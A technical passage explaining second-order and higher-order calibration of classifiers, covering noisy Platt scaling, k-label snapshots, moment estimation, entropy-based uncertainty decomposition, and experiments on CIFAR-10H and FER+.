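After this step, η₁ and η₂ at a given noisy report are weighted averages over items whose original reports were nearby, so they can't oscillate on scales much finer than the noise, whatever the original model. The 2025 paper uses this to bound the slope of the curve for the mean. The 2026 paper proves that both functions are analytic, so the error of their best polynomial approximations falls exponentially as the degree rises. The proof relies on a property of the sech curve and does not automatically carry over to normally distributed noise.

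Estimating the calibration error then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on n held-out items and add noise to each mean and variance.
2. Fit a polynomial in the noisy mean and variance that predicts the first label. This estimates η₁.
3. Fit another polynomial that predicts the product of the two labels. This estimates η₂.
4. Limit both estimates to values between 0 and 1, and average |η₁ − m| + |η₂ − (m² + σ²)| over the items, using the noisy m and σ².

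### How fast the estimate improves

Ciosek and colleagues prove that the expected error of this estimate is at most a constant times log^(3/2)(n)/√n. The constant depends on h but not on f*(x), the inputs, or the original model. The logarithmic factor comes from the degree of the polynomials, which grows in proportion to log n, and from controlling the error over all such polynomials at once.

No method can do much better, because for every bandwidth and every estimator there is a case where the expected error is at least 1/(128√n). The proof uses a model that is always certain of label 1, while the true probability is either 1/16 or slightly higher. If the two probabilities differ by 1/(16√n), n pairs aren't enough to distinguish them reliably, but the calibration errors differ by at least half that amount. It is not known whether the logarithmic factor is necessary.

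The upper bound is informative only for very large samples. With h = 1/64 and 20,000 pairs, the polynomials in the theorem have degree about 1,600 and about 2.6 million coefficients each. The constants in the proof then give a bound above 1,000, although the calibration error cannot exceed 2.25. The evidence that the method works with realistic amounts of data comes from experiments, which use much smaller polynomials and a slightly different fitting method.

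The estimate also applies to the model with noise added, not the original model. Suppose a model correctly reports a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.06 for every item, so its second-order calibration error is zero. With noise at h = 1/64, the reported mean is off by 0.018 on average, so the noisy model's error is positive. The estimate is relevant to a user who deploys the noisy model, as Ciosek and colleagues propose.

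If a model's reports are constant within each of B fixed bins, the error of the natural estimate shrinks in proportion to √(B/n), and noise does not improve this rate. If the bins become finer as n grows, to approach the error of a model without bins, the rate is n^(−1/4) under a limit on how fast η₁ and η₂ change. Reducing the estimation error tenfold then takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times at a rate of 1/√n. The paper therefore claims a new setting rather than faster estimation with fixed bins.

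### Second-order Platt scaling

The fitted polynomials also provide a correction, which the paper calls second-order Platt scaling. For a new input:

1. Run the model and add noise to its mean and variance.
2. Compute a, the estimate of η₁, and b, the estimate of η₂, from the noisy values.
3. If b is below a², raise it to a². If it is above a, lower it to a.
4. Report a as the mean and b − a² as the variance.

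The third step is necessary because the two polynomials are fitted separately and can give inconsistent values. The average of f*(x)² must be at least the square of the average of f*(x) and at most the average of f*(x). If a is 0.7 and b is 0.55, the corrected variance is 0.55 − 0.7² = 0.06. If b is 0.47, the variance would be −0.02, so the procedure raises b to 0.49, which makes the variance zero.

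With the exact η₁ and η₂, the corrected model is perfectly second-order calibrated. With estimated values, its expected calibration error is at most a constant times log^(3/2)(n)/√n, the same rate as before. Clipping adds little error, because it increases the error in b by at most twice the error in a.

As before, well-calibrated variances can still be uninformative. If the model's original variance estimates do not indicate which items it gets wrong, the corrected variance will be nearly the same for every item.

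### Experiments with simulated and real labels

The first experiment used artificial data with known probabilities and an ensemble of five small networks. At every sample size n tested, from 500 to 50,000, the polynomial method estimated the noisy model's calibration error more accurately than binning or kernel smoothing. Its estimation error fell roughly as n^(−0.70), compared with n^(−0.33) to n^(−0.55) for the alternatives. The lower bound concerns the worst case, so a rate faster than 1/√n doesn't contradict it.

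The second experiment tested the correction on an ensemble of 20 networks, all trained on the same 24 examples. The ensemble's reported variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. After the researchers fitted polynomials with 169 coefficients each to 20,000 pairs, with h = 1/64, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the second-order calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04. However, someone with 20,000 labelled pairs would do better to train the model on some of them.

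A simulated clinic shows why the size of the variance estimates matters as well as their ranking. The clinic can refer borderline patients to a specialist panel, and the net gain from a referral is 2(f*(x) − 0.5)² − 0.06. Some patients are truly ambiguous, with f*(x) near 0.5, while others belong to one of two hidden subtypes, with f*(x) near 0.12 or 0.88. The model's mean prediction is about 0.5 for both groups, but its variance estimate is about 0.01 for the ambiguous patients and 0.06 for the others.

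The model ranks the two kinds correctly but underestimates the variance for the hidden subtypes, which is actually about 0.145. It therefore predicts a gain of about 0.06 per referral in this group, when the actual gain is about 0.23. The uncorrected model does as well as the corrected one if the clinic refers everyone with a positive predicted gain, but it excludes nearly the whole group if the clinic requires a larger gain, such as 0.1. Second-order Platt scaling stayed close to the best possible result at every threshold from zero up. Methods that corrected only the mean referred almost nobody, because they treated every borderline patient as ambiguous.

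The last experiment used real votes from a weather sentiment dataset with 300 items and 20 votes per item. The task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. Among the top 5% of items chosen by each method, the expected number of disagreements per 100 items was as follows.

| Method | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of f*(x) | 49.8 |
| Second-order Platt scaling | 46.4 |
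| Correcting only the mean, using both scores | 30.9 |
| Five methods using only one score | about 26 |

The experiment uses real votes, but the researchers constructed two scores per item instead of using a trained model. They designed the scores so that neither alone could separate disputed items from clear ones. They also reversed the labels of half the clear items, so that the average label was near 0.5 in both groups, and used separate data to choose settings that favoured their method. Each calibration item contributed all its votes rather than one pair. The experiment shows that the correction can use a signal in real votes when one exists, but it does not show that an ordinary model's variance contains such a signal.

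### The cost of the noise

The evidence on how much the noise harms performance comes from the 2025 paper, in which Ciosek and colleagues tested text classifiers on film reviews and spam and an image classifier on CIFAR. Noise with h = 1/64 had almost no effect on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. However, the researchers had trained the networks with a loss modified to allow for the noise, so the results don't show what happens when someone adds noise to a finished model, the situation post-hoc correction is meant for. The noise also means that a model can give different predictions for the same input on different occasions.

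The tests covered only the predicted probability, and noise of the same size distorts a variance estimate more. With h = 1/64, a variance estimate of zero becomes 0.018 on average after the noise is added. The best pair model on CIFAR-10H had an average variance estimate of only about 0.005 per class. The correction removes the upward bias, but it cannot recover differences between small variances that the noise has hidden.

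To choose h, Ciosek and colleagues recommend trying values from 1/16 down to 1/1,024 on separate data and keeping the largest one that does not noticeably reduce performance. A larger h makes the calibration error easier to estimate but changes the model more. Since AUROC depends only on the mean, a user who cares about the variance should also check how well the corrected variances still distinguish between items.

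## Calibrating a predicted distribution of probabilities with k labels per item

Two labels per item determine the mean and variance of f*(x) within a group, but very different mixtures can have the same mean and variance. Higher-order calibration requires a model to predict the whole mixture correctly. Kth-order calibration is a weaker version that we can test with k labels per item.

### Higher-order calibration

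For each input, a higher-order predictor outputs a mixture, which for two labels is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Ahdritz and colleagues call the predictor higher-order calibrated if each input's predicted mixture equals the actual mixture of f*(x) over that input's group. A group is either all inputs with the same predicted mixture or all inputs in one cell of a chosen partition.

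In the X-ray example, a mixture with half its weight on 0.4 and half on 0.6 is wrong for both the ambiguous and the clear-cut scans, although its mean is right. It would still meet Hoarau's condition for epistemic calibration, which concerns only the mean.

The definition also applies to models trained without repeated labels. An ensemble of eight networks, for example, outputs a mixture with a weight of 1/8 on each network's prediction. We can therefore ask whether the disagreement among its members matches the spread of f*(x).

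Checking this directly would require knowing f*(x) for many items in the group. With 1,000 labels per item, we could estimate each f*(x) to within about 0.03, but few datasets have close to that many labels per item.

### The kth-order projection

Ahdritz and colleagues therefore compare mixtures by the labels they would produce. To generate a k-snapshot from a mixture, draw a probability p from the mixture, then draw k independent labels from p. The distribution of the resulting snapshots is the mixture's kth-order projection. With two labels, the probability of exactly j positives is

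C(k, j) × E[p^j (1 − p)^(k−j)],

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k.

The three mixtures from the section on pairs are indistinguishable with two labels per item. The table shows their third-order projections as expected numbers of items per 1,000.

| Mixture | 0 positives | 1 positive | 2 positives | 3 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.455, half at 0.945 | 81 | 207 | 243 | 469 |
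| 60% at 0.5, 40% at 1 | 75 | 225 | 225 | 475 |
| 11% at 0, 89% at 0.786 | 118 | 96 | 354 | 432 |

A third label makes the mixture in the last row easy to recognise. The other two mixtures still differ by at most 18 items per 1,000 in any column, so telling them apart takes many items or more labels per item.

### kth-order calibration

A predictor is kth-order calibrated if, in every group, its predicted distribution of k-snapshots equals the kth-order projection of the group's actual mixture. This projection is the distribution we see when we collect k independent labels for each item in the group, so we can check calibration with held-out snapshots even though we can't observe f*(x).

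kth-order calibration is ordinary calibration when k = 1 and is equivalent to the second-order calibration of Johnson and colleagues when k = 2. A predictor that is calibrated for three labels is also calibrated for two on the same groups, since deleting a random label from a 3-snapshot leaves a 2-snapshot. As k grows, the share of positives in a snapshot approaches f*(x), and kth-order calibration approaches higher-order calibration.

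Ahdritz and colleagues treat each snapshot as a label distribution, so two positive labels out of three become the probability 2/3. A distribution of 3-snapshots is then a mixture with weights on 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which we can compare with any other mixture.

This mixture is more spread out than the one it comes from, because a small number of labels varies by chance. Its variance is

Var(f*(x)) + E[f*(x)(1 − f*(x))]/k.

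For the ambiguous scans, f*(x) has no variance, but a 2-snapshot is 0 with probability 1/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its variance is 0.125. The spread of the snapshots is therefore a poor estimate of the spread of f*(x) when k is small.

### Wasserstein distance

A predicted distribution of snapshots rarely matches the observed one exactly, so we need to measure the gap. Ahdritz and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

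Suppose all members of an ensemble predict 0.7 for every item in a group, while f*(x) is 0.5 for 60% of the items and 1 for the other 40%. The percentages of 3-snapshots are as follows.

| Positives out of three | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 47.5% |

The prediction puts 21.6 percentage points too much probability on two positives. To correct it, we move 13.2 of those points to three positives, 3.6 to one positive and 4.8 to zero positives. Each step of one positive changes the share of positives by 1/3, so the total movement is (0.132 + 0.036 + 2 × 0.048)/3 = 0.088. Ahdritz and colleagues measure the distance between label distributions by adding the absolute differences over all labels. With two labels, this doubles the result to 0.176, on a scale from 0 to 2.

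They call a predictor ε-kth-order calibrated if this distance is at most ε in every group, and they define ε-higher-order calibration the same way for the mixtures themselves. They also prove that projection never increases the distance. The snapshot distributions in this example are 0.176 apart, so the ensemble's mixture must be at least 0.176 from the actual one. The distance between the mixtures is 0.48.

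Total variation distance, the obvious alternative, ignores how similar two snapshots are because it treats them as unrelated categories. With 100 labels per item, predicting 51 positives when there are 50 counts as just as large an error as predicting none.

The problem gets worse as k grows. Suppose f*(x) is 0.5 for every item and the model predicts 0.51. The total variation distance between the snapshot distributions is about 0.08 with 100 labels per item and 0.68 with 10,000, and it approaches its maximum of 1 as k increases further, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.02 for every k.

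A small Wasserstein distance also limits the error in quantities computed from a mixture. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose between a cheap model's answer, an expensive expert's answer and no answer. For a proper loss that ranges from 0 to B, if the predicted mixture is within ε of the actual one, the model's average loss computed from the predicted mixture is off by at most Bε/2. The same bound holds for the loss that would remain if we knew f*(x).

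### Recovering the moments of f*(x)

The ith moment of f*(x) in a group is the average of f*(x)^i, so the first moment is the mean. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, when there are only two possible labels, the first k moments can be estimated from the output of an ε-kth-order calibrated predictor. The estimate of the ith moment is off by at most iε/2, so the estimates are exact if calibration is perfect. If ε is 0.03 and k is 3, the errors are at most 0.015, 0.03 and 0.045.

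To estimate the ith moment, give each snapshot with j positives the value

C(j, i)/C(k, i),

or 0 if j is less than i, and average these values over the predicted distribution of snapshots. The value is the chance that i labels picked at random from the snapshot, without replacement, are all positive. Since the labels are independent draws from f*(x), any i of them are all positive with probability f*(x)^i, so the average over the group is the ith moment. For i = 2, this is the identity behind the covariance of label pairs.

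Suppose each item in a group has three labels, and the shares of items with 0, 1, 2 and 3 positive labels are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Positives | Share of items | Value for 1st moment | Value for 2nd moment | Value for 3rd moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.4 |

The variance of f*(x) is 0.467 − 0.6² = 0.107. Treating each item's share of positives as its f*(x) would give 0.151, about 40% too high. Peale and colleagues warn about this bias when k is small and recommend unbiased estimates. For simplicity, though, they use the shares in their experiments, including on a dataset with only five labels per item.

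The four shares add up to 1, so they contain three independent numbers, and the three moments carry the same information. They still don't determine the mixture. Both of these mixtures produce exactly the shares in the table, apart from rounding:

- 80% of the items spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20% at exactly 1
- 44% of the items at 0.23 and 56% at 0.89

Two mixtures can have the same first three moments even if a fifth of the items always get a positive label in one and no item does in the other. If that difference matters, we need more labels per item or an assumption about the shape of the mixture. The three moments determine the average of any polynomial in f*(x) up to degree three, so they also determine the variance and the label noise.

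### Training a classifier on snapshots

One way to achieve kth-order calibration is to treat every possible snapshot as a class of its own:

1. Collect k independent labels for each training item and count how often each label occurs.
2. Build a network with one output for each possible set of counts.
3. Train it with log loss or another proper loss, using the observed counts as the correct class.
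4. For a new input, take the network's output as the predicted distribution of k-snapshots and compute the moments from it.

Kth-order calibration is ordinary calibration on the enlarged set of classes, so existing calibration methods apply. Johnson and colleagues trained their pair models in essentially this way.

With two possible labels, there are only k + 1 classes, but the number rises quickly as the number of possible labels grows. For ten possible labels, as in CIFAR-10, the number of classes is as follows.

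| Labels per item (k) | Possible snapshots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 220 |
| 5 | 2,002 |
| 10 | 92,378 |

As with pairs, the network may also output a distribution that no mixture could produce.

### Correcting an existing model with snapshots

The post-hoc method needs repeated labels only for a held-out calibration set:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, or take an existing one.
2. Use its predictions to partition the inputs. One group might contain all scans with a predicted probability between 0.60 and 0.65.
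3. Sample held-out items from each group and collect k independent labels for each, for instance by asking k different doctors about each scan.
4. Convert each snapshot into the share of each label.
5. For every new input in the group, output the empirical mixture, which gives equal weight to each of the group's snapshots.

Suppose a group has 50 calibration scans with three labels each, and 10 scans have no positive labels, 10 have one, 10 have two and 20 have three. The method gives every new scan in the group a mixture with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 on 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These are the same shares as in the moment example, so the estimated mean is 0.6 and the estimated variance is 0.107.

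This procedure extends histogram binning, which keeps only the average label in each group. It also corrects the mean, so the original model doesn't need to be calibrated. Earlier work in theoretical computer science had tried to recover complete mixtures from snapshots. Ahdritz and colleagues aim only for the kth-order projection, which they can estimate by counting. As the number of items grows with k fixed, the empirical mixture approaches this projection but not the mixture of f*(x).

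Peale and colleagues use a variant that stores each calibration item's original prediction with its snapshot, which lets them estimate the original model's loss even when predictions differ within a group. They also suggest replacing the model's predictions with the group's average label, except when the model is accurate and the groups are coarse, because the replacement would then discard useful differences between items.

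The post-hoc method is simpler than training on snapshots and doesn't change the network. On a dataset of facial expressions, Ahdritz and colleagues found that it also estimated label noise better when both methods used the same k greater than 1, although the two methods may have used different groups.

### What the partition does

All these guarantees hold for each group as a whole. For example, we could put every input into a single group and always output the mixture for the whole population. This predictor can be perfectly higher-order calibrated, but it gives a patient with an obvious fracture the same prediction as a patient with a healthy bone.

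A coarse partition also increases the measured epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts 0.2 for half the scans and 0.8 for the other half, and f*(x) equals the prediction for every scan. If we group the scans by prediction, the variance of f*(x) within each group is zero. If we merge the two groups, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.09. This variance correctly describes the merged group, but it comes from our partition, since the model had already distinguished the scans.

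Very small groups cause the opposite problem, because a group with one calibration item has only that item's snapshot as its mixture. Ciosek and colleagues cite a proof that calibration can be guaranteed without assumptions about the data only if the set of groups is finite or countable. For such a guarantee, a model with continuous outputs needs a partition or a substitute, such as the noise they add.

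With many classes, even a coarse grid over the full list of predicted probabilities has too many cells. For ten classes, Ahdritz and colleagues instead group images by the model's top class and that class's predicted probability, split into ten equal ranges, which gives at most 100 groups. Peale and colleagues also use ten ranges per class, but choose the boundaries so that each contains the same number of calibration items.

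The best partition depends on the decisions we will use it for. Suppose we can pay a fixed fee to consult an expert who knows f*(x), but must consult the expert on either every item in a group or none. Peale and colleagues prove that, compared with choosing separately for each item, the best shared choice raises the average loss, including fees, by at most half the mean absolute deviation of the reducible loss. The reducible loss is the part of the model's loss that the expert would remove. If the expert would reduce the loss by 0.2 on half the items in a group and by nothing on the rest, the mean absolute deviation is 0.1, so the average loss rises by at most 0.05. A good partition therefore groups items on which the expert would reduce the loss by similar amounts.

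The model's predictions alone may not provide such a partition. In an artificial example from the same paper, f*(x) had the same average in every region, but it was constant in some and oscillated too fast for the model to learn in others. Ten groups based on the input allowed better decisions than 30 groups based on the model's predictions. For photographs, Peale and colleagues suggest adding a feature such as blurriness, which may indicate how much annotators will disagree.

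A mixture can be correct for a group but wrong for every recognisable subgroup. If f*(x) is 0.3 for all scans from one hospital and 0.7 for all scans from another, a mixture with half its weight on each value is correct for the two hospitals combined but wrong for each one. Adding the hospital to the partition would fix this but leave fewer calibration items in each group.

Because the definition covers every group, one badly estimated group determines a predictor's overall error. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the post-hoc method on an artificial problem with one input feature, using 5,000 calibration items with ten labels each. The error was 0.40, on a scale where they give the maximum as 1, compared with 0.96 for predictors that ignored the input. It fell to 0.21 when they left out the noisiest 5% of groups.

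## Separating ambiguous items from gaps in the model's knowledge

When a model predicts a mixture for each input, we can try to work out how much of its uncertainty comes from ambiguous inputs and how much from gaps in its knowledge, usually by splitting the entropy of the prediction into two parts. These parts describe the real labels only if the mixture is right, which is what higher-order calibration requires.

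### The entropy split

The Shannon entropy of a label distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p_y log p_y. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. For two labels, the entropy runs from 0 when the label is certain to 1 when both labels are equally likely. If p̄ is the mean of a predicted mixture, then

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)]),

where E averages over the distributions p in the mixture. The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The first term on the right is the aleatoric estimate, the entropy that would remain on average if we knew which p was correct. The rest is the epistemic estimate. It equals the mutual information between the label and p, and it is never negative because entropy is a concave function.

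The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the formula to a 1965 work by Ash. For an ensemble, the epistemic estimate is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Researchers use this estimate to choose which items to label next, to decide when a model should abstain, and to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a mixture has 60% of its weight on 0.5 and 40% on 1. Its mean is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The two values have entropies of 1 bit and 0 bits, so the aleatoric estimate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 bits, and the remaining 0.281 bits are epistemic. The table compares this mixture with two others that have the same mean and variance.

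| Mixture | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at 0.5, 40% at 1 | 0.881 | 0.600 | 0.281 |
| Half at 0.455, half at 0.945 | 0.881 | 0.651 | 0.231 |
| 11% at 0, 89% at 0.786 | 0.881 | 0.668 | 0.213 |

The split also works with other concave functions in place of H. With p(1 − p), all three mixtures give the same split, 0.21 = 0.15 + 0.06, and two labels per item are enough to estimate it. The Shannon split also depends on the shape of the mixture, so it needs more labels.

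### Why the split alone is not enough

The formula can be applied to any mixture, whether or not the mixture is correct, and it does not include f*(x). If every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5 for the clear-cut X-rays, the formula therefore gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, when in fact all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Trained models have similar problems. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a large benchmark in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, meaning they ranked the images almost identically. This is not conclusive, because the images that people find ambiguous may also be the ones that models learn badly. A better test varies one kind of true uncertainty at a time and checks that only the matching estimate changes. In the same paper, ensembles with the entropy split came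 closest to passing this test, but no method passed fully. In one comparison, a pretrained model's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.312 for a model trained from scratch.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reviews evidence that methods that separated the two kinds of uncertainty in simulated data did not always do so in real data, and that some epistemic estimates reflected disagreement between annotators. Estimated epistemic uncertainty can also collapse, falling even though the training data are as limited as before.

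Some critics object to the formula itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that mutual information is not at its highest under complete ignorance. If a uniform mixture from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance, its epistemic part is only 0.28 bits, while a mixture with half its weight on 0 and half on 1 gets a full bit. The measure also changes when the whole mixture shifts. An even mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 has 0.03 bits of epistemic uncertainty and an even mixture of 0 and 0.2 has 0.11, although both have a variance of 0.01. The paper prefers a split based on variance. (It also lists a third fault, that mutual information can fall when a mixture spreads out around the same mean, but the concavity of entropy rules this out.)

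The complaint about ignorance is much weaker when the mixture describes a group of inputs rather than a state of mind. If f*(x) is 0 for half a group and 1 for the other half, learning f*(x) would remove all uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit. If f*(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, learning it would remove only 0.28 bits on average, so the first group should get the higher figure.

### The guarantee under higher-order calibration

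Ahdritz and colleagues proved that higher-order calibration makes the aleatoric estimate correct on average. Let G be any concave function, such as H or p(1 − p). The aleatoric estimate for x is the average of G(p) over the predicted mixture. If the predictor is higher-order calibrated, that mixture is the distribution of f*(x′) as x′ ranges over the group containing x. Therefore

E[G(p)] = E[G(f*(x′))],

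with the left average over the predicted mixture and the right one over the group. The right side is the group's average true aleatoric uncertainty.

The proof replaces one distribution with an identical one, so it needs no assumptions about the model or the data. The hard part is obtaining a calibrated mixture. The result also concerns averages over a group. If half the scans in a group are evenly ambiguous and half are clear-cut, the estimate is 0.5 bits for every scan, although the true value is 1 bit for each ambiguous scan and 0 for each clear-cut one.

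The epistemic part then measures how far f*(x) typically is from the group's mean. For Shannon entropy, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to p̄ is

E[Σ p_y log p_y] − E[Σ p_y log p̄_y] = H(p̄) − E[H(p)],

because the average of p_y is p̄_y. This is also the amount by which the average log loss would fall if the model predicted f*(x) for each input instead of the group's mean. If the mixture with weights on 0.5 and 1 is calibrated, the model's average log loss is 0.881 bits, and no model could get below 0.6 on those inputs. With squared error in place of log loss, the epistemic part is the variance of f*(x), the grouping loss discussed earlier.

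If the mean prediction is wrong too, the calibration error adds to the loss. For every proper scoring rule, the avoidable loss is the grouping loss plus the calibration error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) uses the same account and proposes new estimators of the grouping loss.

Another definition of the epistemic part is the average divergence between two independent draws from the mixture. Under higher-order calibration, this is the avoidable loss of a model that predicts a random draw instead of the mean. It is twice the variance with squared error. With log loss it can be infinite, as in the mixture of 0.5 and 1, where a model that predicts 1 when f*(x) is 0.5 gives zero probability to a label that occurs half the time.

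### The converse and its counterexample

The theorem also has a converse. If a predictor's aleatoric estimate is correct in every group for every concave function G, then the predictor is higher-order calibrated. Ahdritz and colleagues prove this with the functions

G_t(p) = −exp(Σ t_y p_y),

one for each list t of numbers between −1 and 1. Each function is concave, and its average over a mixture is minus the mixture's moment generating function at t. If two mixtures agree on that function for all such t, they are identical.

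The argument is shorter for two labels. The functions −p, −p², −p³ and so on are all concave between 0 and 1, so correct estimates for them give every moment of f*(x). Together, these moments determine the distribution of f*(x), because its values lie in a bounded interval.

However, few people would accept these functions as measures of uncertainty. For instance, −p assigns more "uncertainty" to a label that is certain to be 0 than to one that is certain to be 1. An entropy is normally symmetric, meaning its value stays the same when we swap the class names.

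The converse fails if we require correct estimates only for symmetric entropies. Suppose the label of every input is certain, and a predictor is always certain of the wrong class. Every symmetric entropy has the same value for the prediction as for the truth, so the aleatoric estimates are correct.

That predictor would fail an ordinary calibration test, but passing one is not enough either. A mixture with equal weights on 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 and one with equal weights on 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 both have a mean of 0.5. In each, the values lie 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 away from the mean, so every symmetric entropy gives the two mixtures the same split. A correct Shannon split therefore requires less than higher-order calibration.

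### Prediction sets for probabilities

A calibrated mixture also gives a set of likely values for f*(x). Ahdritz and colleagues call a set S of label distributions a higher-order prediction set with coverage 1 − α if S contains f*(x) for a fraction 1 − α of the inputs in a group. If the model is perfectly higher-order calibrated, any set that holds 1 − α of the predicted mixture's weight has this coverage.

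For example, suppose the predicted mixture puts half its weight on 0.455 and half on 0.945. If the mixture is calibrated, f*(x) is one of these two numbers for every input in the group. The 95% interval we got from the mean and variance alone excluded no possible value of f*(x).

These sets contain probabilities, unlike the more common prediction sets, which contain possible labels. As with the intervals from pairs, the coverage applies to the group as a whole, not to any particular input.

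If the predicted mixture is only approximately right, the set has to be larger. Suppose the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual mixtures is at most ε. Then we can turn one into the other by moving its weight an average distance of at most ε, so at most a share ε/δ of the weight moves further than δ. Extending S by δ in every direction therefore gives a coverage of at least

1 − α − ε/δ.

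Ahdritz and colleagues suggest setting α and δ to √ε, which guarantees 80% coverage when ε = 0.01. For two labels, their distance adds the changes in both probabilities, so a δ of 0.1 extends each end of an interval by 0.05. Guaranteeing 95% coverage would require extending each end by at least 0.1, even for a set that holds all the predicted weight.

For two labels, an interval can also come directly from the moments that k labels per item reveal. Let m₁, …, m_k be the estimated moments, with m₀ = 1. For even k, the kth central moment is

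c_k = Σ C(k, i) m_i (−m₁)^(k−i),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. (The paper omits the minus sign.) If the moments are exact, the interval

m₁ ± (c_k/α)^(1/k)

contains f*(x) for at least a share 1 − α of the group. With k = 2, this is the Chebyshev interval from the section on pairs.

More labels can narrow the interval. For the mixture of 0.5 and 1, c₂ is 0.06 and c₄ is 0.0042. The half-width of the 95% interval falls from 1.10 with two labels to 0.54 with four, which gives a range of 0.16 to 1. As k grows, the half-width approaches 0.3, the distance from the mean to the farthest value.

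The guarantee is sensitive to calibration error, however, because an error of ε adds kε(1 + m₁)^k/2 to c_k. In the example with four labels, ε = 0.01 adds 0.167, about forty times c₄, and the interval again covers every possible value. The addition is no larger than c₄ only if ε is at most about 0.00025.

### The experiment on CIFAR-10H

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the aleatoric estimates on CIFAR-10H. They trained a wide residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label each and kept 5,000 for validation. They applied their post-hoc method to half of the CIFAR-10H images and tested on the other half. They used the 100 groups described earlier. For each snapshot size k, they drew k of the roughly 50 annotations for each calibration image.

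They treated the annotations of a test image as its f*(x). They measured error as the absolute difference between the estimated aleatoric uncertainty and the average entropy of the annotations in the image's group. For comparison, they tested an ensemble of eight networks and an Epinet, the method with a random input that Johnson and colleagues also tested. Neither used repeated labels.

| Method | Error in aleatoric uncertainty | Accuracy |
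|---|---|---|
| 1 label per calibration image | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| 2 labels | 0.307 | 91.2% |
| 5 labels | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| 10 labels | 0.088 | 91.2% |
| 50 labels | 0.026 | 91.2% |
| Ensemble | 0.308 | 93.2% |
| Epinet | 0.307 | 90.0% |

Calibrating with two labels per image did as well as the ensemble, and using five labels gave roughly half the ensemble's error. For three of the groups with the highest entropy, Ahdritz and colleagues show estimates of 0.46, 0.47 and 0.50, compared with measured values of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.51.

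The errors reported for the post-hoc estimates with one and two labels, 0.501 and 0.307, seem too large to be averages over images, which is how the paper describes them. The mean entropy of the annotations is only 0.17, and these estimates should lie between zero and the true value, apart from sampling error, so their average error could hardly exceed 0.17. The averages may use a different weighting, perhaps an equal weight for each group. The few images on which the model is unsure would then have a large influence, and the error for a typical image would be much smaller than the errors in the table.

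Part of the improvement with k occurs because the method averages the entropies of the snapshots, and small snapshots have lower entropy on average than the distributions they come from. For an evenly ambiguous scan with an entropy of 1 bit, the average snapshot entropy is as follows.

| Labels in snapshot | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

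The method counts the shortfall as epistemic uncertainty. The poor result for two labels is therefore partly due to this way of estimating entropy. An estimate of p(1 − p) based on how often pairs of labels disagree does not have this bias.

Ahdritz and colleagues also looked at the images whose uncertainty was most epistemic or most aleatoric. Those with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty mostly showed objects in unusual ways, such as from odd angles or closely cropped. People identified them easily, so a better model could too. The most aleatoric images were mainly of poor quality or otherwise ambiguous, and annotators disagreed about them. A few of these, including one of a cat held by a person, looked clear to the researchers but had still divided the annotators.

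These examples are encouraging but informal. The post-hoc method gives every image in a group the same mixture, so it can rank groups of images but not the images within a group.

### Results on facial expressions and artificial data

The second real dataset, FER+, has about 36,000 small greyscale photographs of faces. Each photograph has labels from ten annotators, who chose among ten classes such as happy, neutral and sad. The annotators disagreed far more than those for CIFAR-10H, with a mean entropy of 0.6 nats (about 0.87 bits). Because FER+ is larger, Ahdritz and colleagues could compare post-hoc calibration with training a network directly on snapshots. The table shows the error in aleatoric uncertainty.

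| Labels per image | Training on snapshots | Post-hoc calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.418 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.139 |
| 10 | – | 0.041 |

Training on snapshots improved little after the second label. With four labels and ten classes, the network has to choose among 715 possible snapshots, many of them rare. Snapshot training did raise accuracy to about 82%, compared with 80.2% for the post-hoc model, whose top class was unchanged. The comparison is not exact because the groups may differ.

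The error of 0.041 with ten labels is too favorable, because the reference value for each face also comes from only ten labels and so understates the true entropy in much the same way as the estimate does. The estimate agrees closely with what ten annotators would produce, which is a weaker result than agreement with f*(x). The result for 50 labels on CIFAR-10H has the same problem, but the understatement there is much smaller.

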